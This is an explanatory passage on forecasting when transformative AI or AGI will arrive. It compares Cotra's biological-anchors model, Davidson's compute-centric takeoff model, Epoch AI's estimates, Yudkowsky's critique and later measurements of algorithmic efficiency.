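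In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra acknowledged, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and said that of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one. She expected many readers to change her figures, and thought some would reasonably adjust the measured rate in the opposite direction from hers.

An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress grows with the length of the forecast, unlike an error in the compute requirement. If Cotra set the requirement ten times too high, she is wrong by one order of magnitude in every year. If she set algorithmic progress too low by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, she is wrong by one order after ten years and three after thirty. A fixed rate is therefore a reasonable simplification for a five-year forecast but a risky one for a fifty-year forecast.

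Cotra also distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs, which she defined as progress that takes a transformative model from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to broadly feasible. A breakthrough would matter most in the 10% of cases where the requirement lies above the evolution anchor. For those cases, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century, and called the assumption somewhat conservative. It rules out the possibility that researchers find a much better method in the next eighty years.

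### When AI does the research

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) keeps Cotra's framework but no longer holds the rate of progress fixed. The main changes are that hardware and algorithms improve in response to the money and labour put into researching them, and that AI takes over part of that research before it reaches AGI.

For the first change, Davidson borrows from economics the semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort drives progress but ideas become harder to find. In a standard version,

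growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and L is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate and wait for one another, and β is positive because each improvement makes the next one harder. If L grows at a steady rate n, A settles into steady growth at λn/β. The equation therefore gives a reason to expect the smooth curve that Cotra assumed, along with a condition: research effort has to keep growing at the same pace. If it speeds up or levels off, so do the algorithms.

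Davidson expects algorithmic progress to speed up. Astral Codex Ten reproduces his rough calculation of why. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, 4 million researcher-years, by the time AGI exists. A developer that trained the AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months has chips that perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a second. If running one copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, a tenth of those chips can run 100 million copies. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the next doubling would take weeks.

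To model the years before AGI, Davidson assumes that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. He interpolates between the two levels. His median requirement for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which puts the 20% level at 10³². Effective compute for the largest training run would take 5.7 years to grow from the 20% level to the AGI level if it grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. Davidson thinks growth will probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one. He gives about a 60% chance that this period lasts less than five years, leaving aside some kinds of sudden jump that the model omits.

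Until AI can do every research task, how much it speeds up research depends on the tasks that remain. Davidson represents this with a parameter, ρ, that measures how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. He sets it at −0.5, which means that plentiful work is a rather poor substitute for scarce work. Suppose all research tasks are equally important, and AI does half of them in unlimited quantity while people do the other half as before. Research output then rises only fourfold. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output can rise a hundredfold. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, which is why progress in Davidson's central scenario looks much like an ordinary trend until about 2040 and then becomes extremely fast.

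With these changes the median for AGI is 2043, about a decade earlier than in Bio Anchors. Davidson also handles uncertainty more thoroughly. He gives ranges of values for sixteen main parameters and some fifty others, then runs the model many times with values drawn at random (Monte Carlo simulation). This captures uncertainty about the inputs, but not about the equations that connect them. A critic who read the code found that raising the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 1,000, while leaving the 20% level unchanged, makes the early stages of automation arrive about two and a half years sooner. Davidson sets the requirements for the easiest tasks by extending the curve for harder tasks downwards, so raising the requirements for the hardest tasks lowers them for the easiest, though nothing about real tasks suggests such a link.

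### A requirement without biology

Readers who distrust brains and nematodes as a guide to machines can look at Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which gets the requirement from language models. It starts from a measured scaling law:

error = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the avoidable error, which shrinks as developers train larger models on more text. The avoidable error measures how much evidence each token gives a judge that a machine wrote the text.

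Suppose the avoidable error is 0.01 per token. A perfect judge who wants to be ten times as confident in one answer as in the other needs total evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, and so has to read 230 tokens. Epoch AI estimated from a poll of its own staff that real judges need about 53 times as many, or some 12,000 tokens, about the length of two scientific papers. With the values above, and the usual estimate that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, reaching that error takes about 10³² FLOP.

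The method doesn't use the biological anchors, but its estimate of the compute required is just as uncertain. Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times as much compute, so the estimate depends very strongly on how long a text has to fool the judge. Epoch AI's researchers gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for that length. With everything else at its central value, that range alone corresponds to about thirteen orders of magnitude of compute, almost as much as the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Because the method gives an upper bound, they then lowered their estimates, for instance from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

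Epoch AI also treats algorithms differently from Cotra. Its researchers started from the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, with a central estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and an 80% range of roughly 0.24 to 0.78. They multiplied this rate by an uncertain factor for the difference between vision and transformative tasks, and set an uncertain limit on the total improvement. In each simulated future, algorithms improve at a constant rate until they approach the limit, so the multiplier is still steady, but its value is uncertain. The resulting forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2029, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as an extrapolation of current trends and said that they were not its researchers' overall view.

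### Fixed values and decisive inputs

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Bio Anchors was overconfident. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he complained that Cotra had entered core variables, such as the halving times for the price of compute and for algorithms, as single fixed values rather than distributions that change over time. He also thought her rate of algorithmic progress was too slow, and used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years in his own version of the model. He lowered the estimate of the compute a model needs relative to the brain and gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute. Together, these changes moved the median to 2036. But he too had to use single values for the rates, so he widened his personal forecast by hand.

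Cotra published conservative and aggressive sets of inputs alongside her best guess. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guess and 45% with the aggressive inputs, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. This range shows how far the date can move, but not which inputs matter, because many change at once. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the rates, she could have run a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term.

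Treating the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed probably caused less error than choosing the wrong value for it. Suppose the standard deviation is five orders of magnitude for the compute requirement and 0.1 orders a year for the algorithmic rate. After thirty years, the uncertainty in the rate adds up to three orders. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8, so Hobbhahn's correction would widen the forecast by about a sixth. By contrast, shortening the halving time from three years to 16 months, as in the simplified calculation above, brings the date forward by about nine years.

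The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. If hardware keeps improving for long enough, even the evolution anchor eventually comes within reach, so most of the detail about anchors matters little. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that Cotra still did useful work in calculating when the compute would be available. The objection fits the later part of the forecast better than the earlier part. Until the 2040s, spending contributes more than hardware. Once spending reaches its cap, nearly all further growth must come from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so the chance of transformative AI between 2050 and 2100 depends on two trends that Cotra considered shaky.

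nostalgebraist briefly applied the same criticism to algorithms. Cotra had based her entire forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and had acknowledged spending little time on it. He praised her candor but complained that she had put her effort into the wrong things. This objection is better than the one about Moore's law, because readers of a long report with six carefully argued anchors could easily assume that every input had received similar care.

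Defenders of Bio Anchors reply that anyone who dislikes an input can change it. Cotra published the model as code with a spreadsheet and, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), announced a tool that showed other people's forecasts for its parameters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides a website where visitors can enter their own values into Davidson's model. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate with Yudkowsky, defenders of Bio Anchors add that the model has a term for algorithmic progress, that the answer isn't very sensitive to it, and that a sceptic can set the term as high as they like.

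In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander changed several of the model's inputs at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut maximum spending to 0.1% of output, and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress, and faster algorithmic progress, with a halving time of 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The changes partly offset each other, because faster algorithmic progress brought the date forward while less money and slower hardware progress pushed it back, so the small shift doesn't show that the model is robust. To learn how much one input matters, he would have had to change it alone.

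Hadshar's experiment gave a much larger shift. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about quantities close to three of Cotra's inputs. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years. Hadshar's comparison gives Cotra's figure as 2.5 years for both. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for image classifiers to halve every 1.6 years. Putting their medians into the model moved transformative AI to about 2090. Spending made the biggest difference, and slowing the algorithms by the factor of 1.7 barely changed the result. When spending grows and hardware improves that slowly, a moderate change in the rate of algorithmic progress can't bring the date forward much.

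None of these substitutions changed the compute requirement, since the tournament had no question about it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that the requirement spans more than twenty orders of magnitude and that Cotra guessed the other three inputs. It expresses doubt that the exercise should make anyone much less uncertain about the date. The superforecasters seem not to have accepted the framework either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75%. However, their question used a demanding definition of transformative AI, which was growth of more than 15% in the world economy within a year.

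In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date of transformative AI. The evolution anchor works well as a late limit, because someone who expects no transformative AI this century has to explain why developers would need even more computation than evolution used, or why compute and algorithms will stop improving before developers can reach that amount. The early limit is weaker. The cut-off at 10²³ FLOP excludes only what developers had already tried, and faster algorithmic progress can bring a given requirement within reach years sooner.

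Users of Cotra's spreadsheet also can't change the shape of the curve. They can make algorithms improve twice as fast, but the improvement will still be by the same proportion every few years. Someone who expects long periods of little progress, followed by a discovery that cuts the compute requirement by a factor of a million, can't enter that expectation. A higher average rate could give the same total by 2050, but it would spread the gain evenly and assign the wrong probability to almost every date before then.

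## The case that missing insights cannot be dated from hardware

Cotra's model lets algorithms improve at any speed, as long as they improve steadily. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends mostly on discoveries whose timing nobody can graph, so choosing a better speed doesn't fix the forecast. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so their side is his reconstruction. Cotra, Shulman and several others replied in the comments.

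### Yudkowsky's three factors

In place of C(t) × A(t) ≥ R, Yudkowsky's condition for AGI can be written as

C(t) ≥ H(K(t))

Here K(t) is what people know about cognition and algorithms by year t, and H gives the compute they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. C rises over time and H falls, so at some point they should meet. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to predict that AGI will arrive eventually. To predict the year, a forecaster needs K and H as well as C, but nobody has a good unit for K, and researchers know almost nothing about H.

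Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't predict when the danger would begin without knowing today's minimum. If they guess that the minimum is 200 and that the cleverest person alive has an IQ of 190, they get fifteen years, but that figure is only as reliable as the two guesses.

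Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate the missing value. Yudkowsky objects that brains and machines use resources too differently for this to work. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would date AGI to the year computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks computation is no better a guide than electricity, and seems better only because we know so little about how brains or future AI systems use it.

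The comparison with electricity goes too far. Computation is closer to what makes a brain intelligent than its power supply is, and engineers who borrow the brain's methods will probably need some of the computation those methods require. But Yudkowsky has a good example of how such an estimate can go wrong. When Moravec was writing in 1988, a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, with perhaps some trial runs to adjust the values of the pieces. Moravec had no way of knowing that twenty years later AI would move to methods that use vastly more computation for training than for running the program. His careful estimate of the brain's running speed therefore left out the largest use of computation. Cotra estimated the computation needed for training instead, and Yudkowsky expects the first AGI to use compute in some further way that her parameters don't describe. It might, for instance,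 have an important component that isn't a neural network.

### Why known methods set too high a price

Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can date the next discovery, but he does think it will lower the compute needed to build AGI. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the compute required by the most efficient known method can only fall. An estimate of the compute needed based on today's most efficient method is therefore likely to be too high.

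Yudkowsky gives the example of a calculation from about 2006, which estimated that all of evolution had taken roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far away. He says he dismissed the figure at the time, without knowing that gradient descent would become the standard method. (Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces its errors.) Repeating evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and he expected researchers to learn something about designing one before anyone could run 10⁴³ operations.

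For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale that runs from the compute used by evolution to the compute needed to run a single brain. He estimates that gradient descent has already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude away from evolution, and that further discoveries should move it closer to the single brain. He admits that this mainly helps people who reason badly get a slightly better answer. The scale gives the direction of the next change but not its size or date.

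Yudkowsky also thinks the requirement could eventually fall below the brain's own computation. A neuron fires at most perhaps 200 times a second, while a chip performs about a billion sequential steps. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't generally true, so the brain may need far more operations than a chip to do the same work. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. One commenter disputed this, pointing out that cells copy DNA at close to the minimum energy. Another replied that this disagreement was irrelevant, because a brain can be energy-efficient and still waste operations. The argument about serial speed doesn't depend on energy, but it concerns what is possible in principle, and a forecaster needs to know what people will discover in the next few decades.

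### Running the model backwards

If algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, then older methods should match newer ones when given a modest amount of extra compute. Yudkowsky tested this on past achievements. OpenAI built its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two years after the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. One halving in two years implies that a developer could have matched GPT-2 with pre-Transformer methods and about twice the compute. By the same reasoning, he calculated that the methods of 2006 should have been enough for professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. With about fifty times the compute, the methods of 2006 should have matched anything deep learning had achieved by 2021.

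He found this absurd because in 2006 researchers had little use for fifty times the compute. Networks more than a few layers deep didn't train properly, and making them wider didn't help much. The leading entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. A modern developer would ask why the team didn't train one large model instead. According to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to get much better results by using much more compute.

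Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in a comment that Cotra's halving time is an average over many tasks, so some will have improved much faster. He thought ordinary progress was probably slower than Cotra's rate and that occasional breakthroughs made up the difference. This explains the Go result, but Kokotajlo accepted that it also makes progress hard to predict, because so much depends on when breakthroughs come.

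Cotra answered by defining the compute requirement in a given year. She imagined a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with as much money as it wants and two to five years to solve the task. The requirement is the compute in the cheapest plan that the team could carry out. Under this definition, she thought a good team could have matched the language models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

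Her definition weakens Yudkowsky's test considerably, because it lets the team make its own discoveries. A team that started in 2017 might have invented the Transformer. One that started in 2006 with unlimited computers would have had until 2011, a year before the object-recognition results from which Sutton dates deep learning, and might well have achieved such results early. But nobody has run such a project, so the definition also makes the model harder to check against history. The Transformer case is easier to test because researchers can still train older networks, and results published in 2020 already show Transformers and an older design following different scaling curves.

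### Effective compute when a method stops improving

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic difficulty in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. She asked whether a reasonable amount of extra compute would let the standard search method of chess programs match AlphaGo, or let support vector machines, an older type of classifier, match modern image recognition. She also asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that followed a script to turn users' sentences into questions, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. If an old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's level, no amount of compute will make them equal.

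Effective compute depends on how many times as much compute an old method needs as a new one to get the same result. Suppose the old method's error rate is 0.2 + 1/√C and the new one's is 1/√C, where C is compute. To reach an error of 0.5, the old method needs 11 units of compute and the new one 4, a ratio of 2.8. To reach 0.25, they need 400 and 16, a ratio of 25. The old method can never reach 0.2, so the ratio has no finite value at that level. A forecaster who measured the ratio on easy tasks would have no warning of this.

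Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested that every algorithm has a limited range in which extra compute helps. On his account, researchers keep finding the next algorithm before the last one runs out, and the conversion from new compute to its 2020 equivalent stays fairly predictable. Kosoy replied that she saw no reason for one smooth relation to hold across very different algorithms. Even if it did, a forecaster would need a scale of general ability that covers both today's systems and humans, like chess Elo ratings but for real life. Xu conceded that the hard part was estimating how much 2020 compute a transformative model would need, and that this estimate might be as wrong as a 1950 estimate of the watts it would need.

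Kokotajlo thought that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. Kosoy answered that she had asked what such a figure means, not how large it is. The two questions are connected, because the figure has a meaning if a 2020 team could reach the target with some finite amount of compute, even if nobody knows how much. Cotra argues that a team could, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind local search, and a team with enough compute could in principle do something similar.

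That reply keeps the definition consistent, but it doesn't show that the compute requirement falls smoothly. If deep learning stopped short of AGI and the only remaining 2020 method were something like evolution, the requirement would be at least 10⁴¹ FLOP. A later discovery that made AGI possible at 10³⁰ FLOP would count as at least eleven orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a single step. The halving times that Cotra took from image classifiers measure how quickly researchers improve methods that already work, so they don't indicate when such a discovery will come.

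### What might be missing

Sutton himself believes current systems lack an essential method. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) predicted that AI would move from learning from human data to learning from experience, which he expects to be much more powerful because the learning never has to stop.

Sutton gave his reasons at greater length in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. Sutton regards large language models as both a good and a bad example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, as the lesson recommends, but they learn from a limited supply of text written by people. He called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and estimated that language use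 makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

The interviewers asked whether synthetic data (training examples that computers generate) could replace the missing text. Sutton called it "just a big mistake". Someone has to write the program that generates the examples, and that program describes a far simpler world than the real one. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, engineers would first have to work out which examples were useful, so progress would still depend on their knowledge. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that knowledge.

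Sutton and Javed think the main obstacle is the lack of an algorithm. If a developer updates a language model after every conversation, each new example damages what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some companies avoid it by collecting examples from many users and updating the model in large batches, but that doesn't help a model that has to learn from one person or one robot. Sutton proposes a cure with two parts. Each weight in the network gets its own learning speed, and the system learns those speeds too, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network also keeps growing new units with random starting values, because ordinary training uses up the network's initial random variety. Sutton and his colleagues have published a version of the second part, called continual backprop, in *Nature*. Javed doubts that developers could add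 these algorithms to an existing language model, because a model would have to start learning how to learn when its training begins.

Both founders have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Sutton held it long before the company existed. In his slides from about 2014, the unsolved problem was how a learner could improve efficiently and continuously. Twelve years of growth at 3.6-fold a year would multiply training compute by several million, and he still considers the problem unsolved. He hopes to solve it in the next couple of years and says the whole programme is "within reach". The diagnosis is consistent with the bitter lesson. As Sutton now explains it, AI does need sophisticated algorithms, provided they can use more computation.

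In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI and that researchers have yet to discover the right one. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a single general learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and that this algorithm let people invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how the cortex works, and none has produced a simulation with much practical use.

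The brain shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but not that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes believes they can't, but doesn't argue for this in the essay. If he is right, hardware has almost nothing to do with the date. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train human-level AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were already using for language models in 2022. If so, C passed H(K) for that algorithm years ago, and only the knowledge is missing. He estimates 5 to 25 years, with little confidence, and doesn't derive that range from any trend in computing.

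Cheaper hardware could still help researchers find the algorithm by letting more of them try. At 2020 prices, the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra calculated for a human childhood cost about $10 million. If prices have since halved every 2.5 years, as she projected, the same amount of computation now costs about $2 million, which many more labs can afford. That should raise the chance of a discovery in any given year, but nobody knows by how much.

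Byrnes considered the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof can take mathematicians a very long time to find and still look simple and elegant afterwards. Byrnes also expected language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that Google or a programming library helps. Sutton also sees a limit to what current systems can do. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that AI can handle mathematics because the rules are known in advance, whereas an agent in the world has to learn the rules before it can plan with them. Byrnes still discussed brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a later conversation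 prompted by the interviewer's surprise at how capable AI coding tools had become.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a position closer to current practice. As Scott Alexander summarises it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well use deep learning but won't be language models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. These researchers agree that something is missing, but not on what it is. A forecaster can't use their views to estimate how much work remains, because adding continual learning to deep networks is a very different task from working out the algorithm of the cortex.

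### A discovery can make AGI earlier or later

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky pointed out a tension in his own criticism of Cotra. He had said that estimates based on known methods are predictably too high, and also that those methods would probably fail. But an estimate can be too high only if the method would eventually work.

Suppose that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and that one discovery would make AGI possible at 10²⁹ FLOP. Suppose also that no other method improves, so that without the discovery AGI either takes 10³⁵ FLOP or is impossible.

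| Year of the discovery | AGI arrives if 2020 methods would work at 10³⁵ FLOP | AGI arrives if they would never work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 2060 | 2042 | 2060 |

If 2020 methods would work, discovering a missing insight can only bring AGI forward from 2042. If they would never work, AGI has to wait for the discovery, and no hardware trend limits how long that takes. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in the complaint and distinguished two views. He thinks biological estimates provide very little information about the date, and his own understanding of AI leads him to think Cotra's dates are too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

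In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky defended Bio Anchors by reading it as a loose upper limit on when AGI would arrive. He noted that Cotra never assumed AGI would come from deep learning. She calculated when one expensive route would become affordable, and by then someone may have taken it or found a cheaper one. She expected the model to give too low a probability for distant years such as 2075, because an entirely different route seemed likely by then. She also expected it to give too high a probability for years as early as 2025, when data, testing or regulation might hold developers back. She weighed these errors against each other and treated the output as a rough central estimate.

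The defence answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but the limit still holds only if the expensive route would work. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's exact design, trained in the same way at the scale Cotra had in mind, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky didn't expect that exact design to work either, but he thought something not too far from it probably would, given decades of further innovation. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4, partly by adding methods such as training on human ratings and long chains of written reasoning, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction as he stated it. The record so far fits Karnofsky's view better, since the improved systems are still recognisably based on GPT-3.

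Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Neural networks had been a leading contender for most of AI's history, and deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. If earlier decades had more paradigm changes, he thought this was probably because researchers were making less progress.

Kokotajlo thought forecasters could keep Cotra's framework even if they rejected her anchors. When he entered his own numbers, he ignored all six and chose a probability distribution for the compute requirement directly. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who defended Yudkowsky's reasoning in the comments, replied that choosing this distribution was the whole difficulty. He argued that anyone with good evidence about how compute turns into AGI would nearly know how to build it, and AGI would then be close. Shimi overstates this, because people often have some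 evidence about what a thing will require before they can build it. But he is right that the framework doesn't supply the evidence.

### Starting from today's compute

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander argues that a missing method doesn't imply that AGI is far away, though people who think one is missing often conclude that it is. The Transformer was then nine years old, and modern deep learning, by his dating, was sixteen. If the remaining wait for a discovery is typically about as long as the time since the last comparable one, the median wait is nine years for one as important as the Transformer and sixteen for one as important as deep learning. He gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within five. The growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, might shorten these waits.

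Alexander thinks developers could then use the discovery quickly. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale. A company that adopts a new method in 2030 will already own enough chips to train a model the size of a human brain. So a forecaster who allows time to find a new method, and then another long period for compute to grow, may be counting a delay that won't happen.

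He also claims that extrapolating the progress of language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if they never reach AGI. Companies have little reason to take up a new paradigm while the old one keeps improving. If that improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from the same point at the same rate.

This last step is much less secure than the rest. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says he expects systems built on a new method to perform worse than language models at first, and he thinks large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. A company whose old method had stopped improving would have less to lose, but it would still need a proposal that worked. In 2007 the Netflix contestants had many proposals, and their best result came from averaging them. There is also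 little reason to expect the rate to stay the same. Byrnes expects the step from a first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research, which would be far faster than anything on the current trend.

Alexander uses the history of discoveries to estimate when a new method will arrive, so his dates would be the same if chips had stopped improving in 2020. They leave an even chance that a discovery as important as the Transformer takes more than nine years, and that discovery might not be the one required for AGI. If language models stopped improving in 2028 and the right method arrived in 2040, companies could spend those twelve years adding compute without getting closer to AGI.

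## How large the algorithmic share of progress has been

Researchers can measure how much compute past discoveries have saved. They choose a level of performance and track the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it each year. If reaching that level took 100 units of compute in one year and 25 units two years later, algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Published estimates made this way range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers chose different targets and different models.

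### From image classifiers to language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the method to image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 a newer network, EfficientNet, could match its accuracy with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have cut the cost of the original training run only 11-fold over the same period. Cotra took her starting rate from this study.

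The result is easy to interpret because it is a single ratio between two training runs. But both networks learned from the same labelled photographs, so the 44-fold gain excludes any benefit from better data. It also excludes the compute Google's researchers used to search automatically for EfficientNet's design. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. As in the chess comparison, a harder target might have given a much larger ratio, or no ratio if AlexNet could never have reached it.

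Language models are harder to compare, because few models from different years reach exactly the same error. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues dealt with this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a curve to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, measured on two standard collections of text. They used a scaling law much like the one in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, but added a term that made each passing year equivalent to making the model somewhat larger and training it on somewhat more text. They measured algorithmic progress by the size of this yearly effect.

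"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Even so, the paper concluded that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement over that period.

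The threefold figure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on human ratings of its answers, or use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of the next word in an encyclopaedia article. A study that measures models by their prediction errors therefore misses most of what post-training adds.

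### Measuring capability instead of error

Kosoy had objected to effective compute partly because forecasters had no general scale of ability comparable to chess ratings. Epoch AI has since built one, and makes the same comparison with chess. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best fitted this equation:

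score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. No single test can distinguish both weak and strong models, because weak models score near zero on a hard test and strong models score near 100% on an easy one. But if enough models have taken several tests, the overlap links the tests into one long scale. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability of GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 1.60, and that of GPT-5, released in 2025, is 2.65.

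To separate algorithms from compute, they assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Developers usually increase compute and improve their methods at the same time, so a comparison of successive leading models can't reveal k. Ho and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes that a developer had built with the same recipe. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

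Fixing k at 0.168 made it possible to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

We can check this against the overall trend. If compute for the leading models grows 3.6-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 3.6, or 0.22, to capability each year. Algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.52. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the two contributions account for nearly all of the rise.

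The sixfold estimate is much less certain than this agreement suggests, because it depends on which family supplies k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual gain among the most capable models (95% interval) | Annual gain among the most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

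A lower k means that extra compute helped less, so better algorithms must have contributed more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be four- or fivefold. The last column covers the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Their efficiency improved faster, by about ninefold a year on the central estimate.

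Because benchmarks test the finished model, the sixfold figure includes post-training, which helps explain why it is twice the earlier one. But it excludes the extra compute that some models use while answering. Developers may also have trained some models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make general progress look faster than it was. The equation also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

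### The falling cost of catching up

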